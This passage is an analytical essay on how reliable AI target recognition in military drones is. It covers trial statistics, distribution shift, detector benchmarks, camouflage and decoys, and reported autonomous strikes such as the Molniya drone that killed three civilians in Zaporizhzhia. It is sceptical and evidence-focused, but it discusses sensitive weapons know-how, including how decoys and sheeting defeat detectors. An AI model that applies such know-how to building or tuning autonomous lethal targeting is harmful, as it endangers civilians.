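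Both samples are small. A drone with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would have about a 6 per cent chance of hitting ten times in a row. Ten hits in 20 strikes are compatible with a true rate between about 27 and 73 per cent. The difference between the two units could be partly due to chance, though combat may well be harder than a trial.

*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a 2026 test in which Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, gave seven companies the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and six of the seven did.

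This is better evidence than a maker's claim, because every company faced the same test. But the pass mark was low, since a drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The published rules also mention only one vehicle and no penalty for locking on to the wrong vehicle. Software that pursued anything moving could therefore pass if nothing else was moving nearby.

The ministry also announced, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. This increase in the count doesn't show that the hit rate improved, because crews could have achieved it by launching ten times as many such drones at the same hit rate.

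### Recognition at one or two kilometres

CSIS also reports that target recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War was much less optimistic in May 2025. After almost two years of testing drones with machine vision, it called the technology still "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The drones also had trouble following moving targets.

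Different cameras could explain much of the disagreement. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a truck 7 metres long appears about 7 pixels long at 1 kilometre and about 22 at 300 metres. A zoom lens that narrows the view to about 11 degrees would make the truck roughly ten times as long in the picture. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels in size. An engineer quoted by Velhan says it is especially difficult to recognise soldiers on foot confidently without advanced optics.

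The word "recognition" may also cover different tasks. At 1 kilometre, one system may detect only that an object is a vehicle, another may identify the type, and a third may follow a patch of pixels that the pilot has marked. The Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone fitted with the TFL-1, went on sale to Ukrainian forces in 2026. It can lock on from up to 1,000 metres, according to DroneXL's account of the companies' specifications, but the operator picks the target, so the figure is a tracking range.

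A recognition range also needs an error rate. A model might find 95 per cent of trucks at 300 metres and 40 per cent at 1 kilometre, and its maker could give either distance as its recognition range. CSIS does not report how often recognition succeeded at 1 or 2 kilometres, or how many false detections there were.

### The missing rate of wrong identification

One figure that does concern recognition comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, which says its Avengers software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment that appears in video streams from Vezha, part of the Delta battlefield system, and takes 2.2 seconds to detect each item. The 70 per cent resembles recall, but the ministry does not report precision or explain how it knows what equipment was in the video. If people listed the equipment, the list leaves out whatever they overlooked, so the true share could be lower. Avengers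 analyses video for the military's information system, so the result may not apply to a smaller model on a munition.

The ministry may know more than it has published. According to CSIS, the Avengers team can accurately assess false positives using a separate set of test images, but CSIS gives no false-positive rate for the software.

There appears to be no public figure for how often an armed drone's pilot or software misidentifies targets in the field. CSIS, the Institute for the Study of War, the ministry and The Fourth Law give none. Armies may keep secret records of these errors, but would struggle to make them complete. A drone that has lost its link sends back no picture of its last seconds, and the explosion usually destroys whatever it recorded. If it struck a vehicle 50 kilometres behind the front, the drone's crew may never find out who was inside.

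Incentives may make the records more one-sided. Ukraine's eBall points system gives front-line units extra purchasing power for confirmed strikes, according to DroneXL, so crews have much more reason to document a destroyed tank than a destroyed delivery van.

The evidence on human error is no better. The operators' success rates depend on piloting, jamming and luck, so they do not show how often a pilot mistakes one vehicle for another. CSIS argues that software can detect and classify targets faster and more accurately than operators, who get tired and stressed, but it reports no test comparing the two.

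An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though the models had been trained on a lot of footage of Russian tanks. Hipp, whose company sells such software, expects its next version to match the very best pilots. Missed targets lower recall, but the officer's account does not show whether pilots or software more often mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

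A fair comparison would give pilots and software the same footage and the same few seconds to decide. The footage would need to include civilian vehicles in realistic numbers, because a test with only tanks cannot produce the most serious mistake, which is taking a civilian vehicle for a target. Some pilots should be tested at the end of a long shift, watching delayed video full of interference, because many pilots have to choose targets in those conditions.

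## Why recognition fails when conditions change

A detector's error rate applies only to images like those it was tested on. A model that finds 95 per cent of the trucks on summer roads may find far fewer after a snowfall, even though its weights and class list have not changed. Researchers call a difference between the training images and the images encountered in use a *distribution shift*.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training pictures:

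average training loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

Here Lᵢ is the loss on picture i, and n is the number of pictures. A weapon's user needs a low average loss on the pictures its camera will take, but nobody can calculate that average beforehand. Tamang and colleagues explain that, with enough training pictures, the average loss in training is close to the average loss in use, but only if both sets of pictures come from the same distribution. Roughly, this means that snow, shade or a view from above must be about as common in the training pictures as in use.

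In a *covariate shift*, the pictures change but the right answers do not:

P(x) in training ≠ P(x) in use, while P(y | x) stays the same

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, P(x) is how likely the picture is to occur, and P(y | x) is how likely a label is to be correct for that picture. Snow changes P(x) by making pictures of snow-covered trucks more likely, but it leaves P(y | x) the same because the correct label for those pictures is still "truck". Objects missing from the class list cause a different kind of shift, in which no label on the list is correct.

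Training also uses anything that lowers the loss, including features unrelated to the object. If every tank in the training pictures stands on mud and every car on asphalt, the model can learn to treat mud as evidence of a tank. It will do well on test pictures from the same collection but make mistakes when a tank drives along a road.

Military image collections often cover some viewing angles far better than others. An armed force may have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, which it previously had no use for, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Nobody can easily film Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side, whereas a driverless-car company can send out more cars to film pedestrians.

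### Distance, cover and blur

A vehicle twice as far away appears half as wide and covers a quarter as many pixels. Trees, smoke or a wall can also hide part of it. The model then has fewer features to use, and its score for the right class may fall below the threshold.

Clark (2021) measured both effects in *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations*, a thesis on small drones for American special forces. The team flew a quadcopter over three people at a training site and moved it away in 5-metre steps, with technical help from the drone maker AeroVironment.

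| Surroundings | All three people found | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel field | Up to 30 m | Two at 35 m, none at 40 m |
| Grass, scrub and trees | Up to 20 m | Two at 25 m, none at 30 m |
| Buildings and a few trees | Up to 25 m | Two at 30 and 35 m, one at 40 m |

The software found people in open grass but often missed them once they entered the scrub, even from 20 metres. The project's goal was to detect people at 300 metres by day. Shadows also made the software less reliable. It found both replica weapons from 10 metres but neither from above 15 metres. The test involved only three people, so each missed person lowers the score by a third and the exact distances mean little, but scrub and shade clearly mattered.

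Detection range also depended on the computer. In an earlier simulation, the software found at least 90 per cent of people at up to 60 metres when it had ample processing power. On hardware like the drone's, that range fell to 35 metres in one scene and 20 metres in another. Cameras and onboard computers have improved since 2021, and interviewees in Ukraine have described recognition at a kilometre, but they gave no error rates.

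Motion blur removes fine detail, much as distance does. A camera with a 90-degree field of view might take pictures 1,920 pixels wide, with an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If the drone turns at 30 degrees per second, each edge near the centre of the picture smears across about 5 pixels. This blur hardly affects a truck that fills a third of the frame, but a truck 1 kilometre away is only about 7 pixels long. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but makes the picture darker and grainier, so recognition from a fast drone is harder at dusk than at noon.

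### A new angle and a new sensor

A tank's tracks, wheels and long gun are visible from the side, but from directly above it looks more like a rectangle with a smaller shape on top. A model that has learned only the side view may have few useful features for recognising the tank from above.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental recognition program (Defense One, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep*, 2021). The program first did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It was then given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this second set of data, while its own confidence was 90 per cent.

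For a calibrated model, those two numbers would match. Here they were 65 percentage points apart, so a confidence threshold of 0.8 might have accepted most of the mistakes. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. The figures also come from a general's spoken summary, not a published study. Some later accounts present the 25 per cent as the score in "real conditions", although Defense One describes only a test with data from a second sensor.

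The United States has since had trouble moving recognition software from one kind of platform to another. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a podcast episode from March 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson says that engineers adapted Project Maven's models, which had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks, to run on drones and look for Chinese warships. They supplied a huge amount of data from the region, and the models sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. Overall, she says, automatic target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". She also mentions late deliveries, disputes between offices and the difficulty of fitting the software to many types of drone, so the change of sensor may not be the main reason for the failure.

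### Civilian detectors on military images

The 2026 comparison by Liezenga and colleagues is a much better documented test of changed conditions. The team examined how well free models trained on civilian pictures work in a military setting. The military test images are not public, so none of the models could have been trained on them.

The images came from 80 videos. Drones filmed 13 at a military site in Fontevraud-l'Abbaye, France, in mild weather with some rain, and ground cameras filmed the other 67 near Kongsberg, Norway, in snow. Trees or rain partly hid some objects. The vehicles included T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, self-propelled howitzers, armoured personnel carriers, cars and vans.

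The team had merged the labels into two, "person" and "vehicle", so COCO's classes for bicycles, motorcycles, trains, boats and aeroplanes also counted as "vehicle". The test would therefore have scored a tank labelled "boat" as correct.

The team ran each detector twice, first *zero-shot*, with no extra training for the task, and then after fine-tuning on VisDrone's civilian drone footage. That footage has the right viewpoint and many small objects but no tanks. The table gives average precision out of 100, at a required overlap of 0.5, for the largest version of each detector in the published results. For D-FINE this is only a medium-sized version, because the larger ones needed too much computing power to train.

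| Detector | Air, zero-shot | Air, fine-tuned | Ground, zero-shot | Ground, fine-tuned | All, zero-shot | All, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| YOLOv9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 14.3 | 22.7 | 18.7 |
| YOLOv10 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 | 24.5 | 16.9 |
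| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 27.1 | 20.6 |
| RT-DETR | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 | 29.3 | 27.3 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 26.2 | 25.7 |

Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage raised every detector's score on aerial views but lowered it on ground views. YOLO11's ground-view score fell the most, from 26.7 to 10.6. Overall scores also fell, partly because four-fifths of the frames were taken from the ground. RT-DETR scored highest in every column of the table, and a smaller version of it reached 27.1 on aerial views after fine-tuning.

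Size made a bigger difference than viewpoint. On the stricter COCO metric, the zero-shot RT-DETR model scored 7.7 for small objects, 25.0 for medium ones and 54.9 for large ones. Fine-tuning raised its score for small objects only to 8.1 and cut its score for large ones to 39.7. It also cut YOLOv5's score for large objects from 58.9 to 24.0. YOLOv5's original training data had included plenty of large objects, and the new footage probably shifted its features towards small objects seen from above.

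The study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place or season, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from snowy Norway. The zero-shot models did better in the snow, probably because objects filmed from the ground were larger in the picture. Snow may still make recognition harder, but measuring its effect would require filming the same vehicles from the same positions with and without it.

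### Background, season and weather

Project Maven's models have had to work in many different environments. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that the early models labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017. In Afghanistan the next year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

The models improved, but some that had success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Jungle also hides people, so the unfamiliar background may account for only part of the drop. The review does not define "success", so the 30 per cent could reflect missed people, false detections or both.

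The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, states that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The summary adds that the training data came mostly from deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere. Katie Livingstone, in Air Force Times, attributes the figures to the Pentagon and puts the rate below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

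People also see badly through fog, and without a matching figure for the analysts in bad weather, we cannot know whether their lead over the software grew or shrank. The scores also leave out speed, the software's main advantage. In one case from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and Maven found him in the same video in under a second.

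Maven's models worked poorly in snow when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Manson says in the podcast that they had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find vehicles, though Manson gives no scores from before and after the retraining.

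Maven has since spread through the American armed forces, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made it an official programme and pushed every service to adopt it by September. Yet Livingstone was still quoting accuracy figures from 2024. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, it would report 1,000 false targets in an area 10 kilometres by 10. Analysts can check these against other intelligence, but a weapon searching the same area alone would have to reject them itself.

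### Damaged and modified vehicles

The same review mentions that Maven's models struggled to recognise Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A tank without a turret lacks the gun and much of the outline that the model learned. Soldiers also change the outline of working vehicles by adding nets, cages and extra armour.

The army loses little if the model misses a burnt-out tank, but it wastes a munition if the model labels the wreck "tank" and the army fires at it. More training pictures can teach the model to recognise tanks in every state of repair, but then the label no longer helps to pick out the ones that still work. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 US Army exercise in which a program searched satellite images and proposed a target, which soldiers confirmed before the system passed it to a rocket launcher. The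 target was a decommissioned tank, which was correct for the exercise, but the label "tank" would have been correct whether or not the vehicle could still move.

### Losing a target after lock-on

Tracking can fail even when the classifier labels the target correctly. A simple tracker stores the image patch containing the target, searches for the best match near the same place in the next frame, and updates the stored patch as the target's appearance changes. If the patch includes some of the ground, each update can add a little more, and after enough frames the tracker may be following a bush beside the target.

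Recognition is difficult in the last seconds of a dive. A drone flying at 30 metres per second closes from 30 metres to 15 in half a second, and the target doubles in width in the image over about a dozen frames. Dust, smoke or a similar shape nearby can make recognition harder.

Combat footage published in late January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and striking a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War counts this among the glitches reported in the Lancet's lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. The tracker may have moved from the vehicle to the debris, or the steering may have failed. The video alone does not show which of these happened or how common the problem was.

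A better classifier might not have prevented the miss, because tracking does not depend on the class. Some systems rerun the detector during the dive to check that the tracked object still has the right label. This helps if the tracker drifts onto debris, but less if it switches from one truck to another.

Russia has since put lock-on into cheaper drones. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that the Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov saw lock-on working in intercepted footage from the fixed-wing Molniya. Six of seven companies passed the Ukrainian government's 2026 test against a moving vehicle, so tracking has probably become more reliable since the Lancet video, at least under test conditions.

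### Camouflage and decoys

Conditions can change naturally, as when it snows, but an enemy can also change them on purpose. Camouflage can lower the software's recall by making it miss real targets, and decoys can lower its precision by making it report targets that aren't there.

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. He told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate that no published test supports, though it runs against his commercial interest. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works better in large offensives, when vehicles are moving in the open.

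The Lancet's maker, ZALA, advertises software that can identify a camouflaged deployment point. The Institute for the Study of War found that combat footage up to mid-2025 showed Lancets striking some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. ZALA's claim is newer than much of that footage and concerns the scout drones that find targets for the Lancet, but it still lacks independent evidence.

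People can also try to protect civilian objects from recognition. A Russian drone whose software had apparently been trained to recognise propane tanks killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that people there have since put plastic sheeting around such tanks to disrupt image recognition. Ukrainian experts had read the drone's code, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), so the defenders had some idea of what the model looked for. There is no public evidence yet that the sheeting works.

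Decoys can fool a detector even if, as CSIS has argued, software classifies targets more accurately than tired and stressed operators. If a decoy produces the same features as the tanks in the training set, the detector will label it "tank". That label is correct by the standard of its training, and the detector has no other information about real tanks to check it against. The same picture may fool a person, but a person can also wonder why a valuable launcher has stood in the open for three days without a crew.

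Engineers can train the classifier with a separate "decoy" class, or with photographs of known decoys marked as background. This works only if the camera can pick up a difference between the decoy and the real vehicle, and at long range it cannot pick up a difference of a few centimetres. A second sensor can help because the decoy then has to match the vehicle's heat or radar echoes as well as its shape. Even so, a model that recognises one type of decoy may miss the next. CSIS describes frequent retraining in Ukraine, which suggests that the models do not reliably recognise decoys without it.

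### Retraining and its limits

When conditions change, engineers usually collect pictures of the new conditions, label them and fine-tune the model. Maven did this overnight in 2022, but it had a rich country's satellites and cloud computers, and its target was a column of tanks stuck on a road. Retraining is harder for most targets. Training one model might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and of more than 1,500 Maven models in 2021–22, only about two dozen were left for use in Ukraine.

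Kramer (2026) reports in *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* that Ukraine's military will open millions of drone videos to Ukrainian companies and firms from allied countries to widen the supply of training data. The plan has raised ethical concerns because some of the videos show drones attacking people.

Other methods need less new material. Tamang and colleagues distinguish them by the data engineers have from the new conditions. Transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning, needs labelled pictures. *Domain adaptation* needs only unlabelled ones, so raw footage of a snowy front could be enough. *Domain generalisation* uses none. Instead, engineers train the model on varied material in the hope that it will cope with conditions nobody has filmed. An army would most want domain generalisation before a war begins, but it cannot test the resulting model on conditions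 it has no pictures of.

Someone also has to notice that conditions have changed. Tamang and colleagues write that there is no established best practice for detecting shifts in complex data such as images. A drop in confidence scores is an unreliable warning, because the Air Force program's scores stayed high while it was mostly wrong. The surest check is to label a sample of recent pictures and count the classifier's mistakes, which takes time and people.

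Retraining can make a model worse at recognising things it recognised before. Detectors fine-tuned on VisDrone, for example, got worse at recognising objects seen from the ground. Engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old pictures with the new ones, but they still have to repeat the earlier tests. If they train the model to recognise a tank covered in branches, it may also start to report more bushes as tanks. A rushed update before an attack leaves little time for these tests.

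The pictures most useful for retraining can also be the hardest to get. Crews of the US Navy's P-8 aircraft wiped their hard drives after each submarine-hunting mission, and Maven's team had to overcome some resistance before it could collect the data. Most footage from one-way drones comes from those that keep a working radio link, but a drone that selects its own target is most useful where the link has failed. The training set can therefore easily end up with few pictures from the places where the software has to work without an operator.

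## Strikes in which software chose the target

People on the ground can't easily tell whether a drone picked its own target or a pilot chose it. To show that software made the choice, an investigator needs evidence that no person selected the target and that the drone carried software able to select it. Few reported strikes have evidence on both points, and most of the evidence that exists comes from the people who built the weapon or were fighting against it.

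### Kargu-2 munitions in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small exploding quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It can fly autonomously or under manual control, according to the American public broadcaster KPBS (2021). STM claims that onboard machine learning lets the drone attack fixed or moving targets, including vehicles and people.

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, which Turkey was supplying, broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in a March 2021 report. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the paragraphs that made the Kargu-2 famous. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down supply convoys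 and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operator.

Because of the word "or", it is unclear which weapon made any particular attack. The second statement describes how the munitions had been set up, and a munition that can attack without a radio link may still have had one. The panel called this a "fire, forget and find" capability, and "find" suggests that the software searched for targets rather than following an object that an operator had already marked. But the reprinted paragraphs don't identify a specific attack in which this happened. The side that had the Kargu-2s was also responsible for the jamming they describe, so its operators may have had less reason than crews in Ukraine to give up the radio link.

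The panel also did not explicitly say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, as KPBS pointed out. In an article that Rešlová also reprints, The Verge took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, the sentence about casualties comes straight after a mention of the Pantsir S-1, an anti-aircraft missile system, and goes on to how crews used its sensors. It therefore seems to refer to Pantsirs that the drones destroyed, though people may well have died in them.

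Experts disagreed about how strongly the passage suggests an autonomous attack. Zachary Kallenborn, who wrote about the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" an attack by a machine-learning system. He also remarked that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that long-range missiles and howitzers were also used in the fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

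### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a much more direct claim, about a test that had taken place some two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice about the article, describes him as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry.

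By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine sent ten quadcopters in "Terminator" mode towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew to a set area and searched it for targets. Nobody had a control link or saw any video, and he said that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

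No footage of the attack or other direct evidence has appeared, as the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal noted. The result is inferred from what the piloted drones found later. The test took place during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, when artillery and ordinary drones could also have killed soldiers in the area. Pictures taken just before the launch would help to rule that out, but nobody has published any. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the toll as two Russian soldiers, "if true".

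Even if the drones killed them, the software may have selected the truck they were sitting in or standing next to, rather than selecting them as people. The published accounts do not include the drones' class list, so it is unclear whether "person" was on it.

The claim that the drones kill everything they see is also probably somewhat exaggerated, because detectors miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center, which Kokhanovskyy heads according to 24 Kanal, estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets. If it took one drone to hit each soldier and one to hit the truck, the other seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have missed, crashed, hit something worthless or found nothing.

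Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Officially, the country does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in showing that such drones work, and he told reporters he would very much like to use full autonomy. But he made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, even though it fits poorly with his government's position. The test may well have happened roughly as he described it, but his account is the only evidence for it.

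24 Kanal reports that the test was carried out once and not followed up because Ukraine's rules require a person to make the final decision to strike. A major in a Ukrainian drone regiment told reporters that his unit uses automatic lock-on and guidance in the last metres, but does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

### The Russian V2U

Wreckage of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, is available to examine. Tom's Hardware dates its combat use to February 2025. That June, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using it in the Sumy region and that it searched for and selected targets with AI, according to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). Software writes the summaries in the OECD's database of AI incidents, so they are best used to find other reports.

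CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, describes the V2U in more detail. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres, or over 100 with a petrol engine. Its computer is a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. CSIS relies on Ukrainian technical examinations, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and public sources, and does not mention taking a drone apart itself.

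The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, through which an operator could have stayed in contact. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so an operator could not have approved or stopped their attacks after launch.

A drone without a link could still fly to fixed coordinates, so CSIS also considers the software. The V2U reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 network, a small detector of the kind that Liezenga and colleagues tested on military images. CSIS writes that the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which processes one frame at a time and gives each object a class from its list. Perhaps the drone has very broad classes, or other software handles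 motion. CSIS does not provide a class list that would resolve the question.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and that it has kept doing so "despite resulting civilian casualties". In CSIS's main example, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled above them and then attacked together. CSIS believes this shows that the drones selected the target and made decisions as a group.

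The timing weakens that reading, because the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July, after the May attack, still had modems. Unless the seven drones differed from those, an operator may have been able to see the crowd and redirect them. People on the ground could see the drones circling but could not tell why.

CSIS suggests that the drones may coordinate without radio by recognising markings painted on each other's wings. This would let six or seven fly in formation and scatter when one is shot down. CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference that nobody can confirm with certainty.

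Investigators have also used flight paths as evidence that a person was steering. ZALA, the Lancet's maker, said the munition had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian technical specialists consulted by CSIS thought the manoeuvres in the strike footage looked more like an operator steering the munition than software guiding it alone. Video can therefore be evidence for or against autonomy, but experts have to judge what software could plausibly have done, and that changes as software improves.

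Ukrainian outlets reported in September 2025 that V2Us without a link had attacked groups of people, including at a market. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects these reports. They appeared after Ukraine had found V2Us with modems and shortly before V2Us without modems were found. The summaries give no date for the market attack, which could be the one in May, and no basis for concluding that software, rather than an operator, had chosen the crowd.

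### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya began as a very cheap drone that volunteers built from foam and plywood in garages. Russia then used state money to mass-produce it, and launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, according to CSIS. The standard model has only lock-on and does not classify its targets.

After months of trials with the V2U, Russia is thought to have begun tests in May 2026 of a Molniya drone that chooses its own target. On 3 July, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. Its source was the electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, known as "Flash". Ukraine had already found wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna.

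Three days later, a group of about six drones flew towards the city. Ukrainian air defence officials said none of them was transmitting radio signals. Operators had programmed one to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the object to hit. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks.

The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and did not reach a tank. It struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, all named in The Insider's account. The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August, and the other accounts rely on it, so together they count as one source.

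### What investigators found in the drones

Ukrainian commanders first suspected the drones were autonomous because they had no antennas, and then looked for other signs. The table lists the main findings, as Meduza relays them, and the conclusions they support.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Nobody could approve or stop the attack | The drone may have been flying to a fixed point |
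| No radio signals from the group | Nobody was receiving live video by radio | A silent drone can still receive commands |
| Camera and Jetson Orin | The drone could run a detector | The same parts can serve navigation or lock-on |
| Stored images of terrain | The drone could navigate without satellites | How it chose a target |
| Code naming types of target | The software could recognise and attack those types | Which object it chose on this flight |

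A pilot can also steer a drone over a fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna and gives off no radio signals. But such a drone carries a spool of cable, which investigators would probably notice, and the published accounts do not mention one.

Finding a Jetson Orin in a weapon is weak evidence by itself that software chose the target. Ukraine has reported finding the module in four Russian weapon families, including the S-71M cruise missile. It costs a few hundred dollars and is easy to buy second-hand. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in the recovered Molniyas were Jetson Orins, a rare confirmation from outside Ukraine. The company said that it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track them once they are resold.

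The modules were not encrypted, so investigators could open the files. According to Ukrainian officials, these included terrain images for navigation and code that showed which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The code matters most because a petrol station stays in one place, so a drone could reach it without a classifier by comparing the ground with stored images, much as cruise missiles have long reached buildings.

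Very little of this class list is public. Propane tanks are the only type the accounts connect with the strike, usually as an example or with a word such as "reportedly". International Business Times mentions "military truck", "person" and fuel storage tanks as typical categories for this kind of weapon, not as entries read from the module. A list of names would also give only part of the target profile, because it would not show what confidence score the drone required, whether it ranked some types above others, or what else the network mistakes for a propane tank.

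It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza writes that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware refers more broadly to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Some drones in the attack failed to explode, and Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

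If the readable module came from another drone in the group, it would still be good evidence of the fatal drone's software, because six drones launched together probably ran the same code. But it would not show what the fatal drone detected in its last seconds. Ukraine, which examined the wreckage, is a party to the war, and no independent laboratory is publicly known to have checked the code.

Defenders have put sheeting around propane tanks, which suggests that they believe the finding. The most likely explanation is still that software chose the aim point on 6 July. Lock-on needs an operator to mark the target, and without an antenna the drone could not have shown an operator the station as it approached. Navigating to a fixed point would not require code for recognising tanks. Someone could have left that code switched off, but nothing in the accounts suggests this.

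### Why three people died

The known facts do not show that the classifier made a mistake. Investigators think the drone was heading for propane tanks when it hit the apartment building. If so, the classifier may have labelled its target correctly, and the failure was in the flight to the target, which a better classifier would not have prevented.

The software may also have applied a wrong label. If, for example, it mistook a round ventilation duct on the building for a tank, the drone would have steered towards the duct and hit the wall, leaving much the same wreckage. Only a record of the software's detections or video from the drone's last seconds could distinguish the two explanations, and the published accounts mention neither.

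The human decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station beside an apartment building mattered more than the classifier's label. Even if the drone had flown perfectly and hit a full propane tank, the explosion could have killed people too. Whether a petrol station can be a lawful target is a separate question.

The lack of a live link to a pilot may also have contributed. A pilot watching live video might have seen the building or the people below and turned away. But pilots also hit buildings by mistake, and one who wanted to attack the station might have carried on. The drone's software was apparently trained to find tanks, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it could also detect nearby people or break off an attack because of them.

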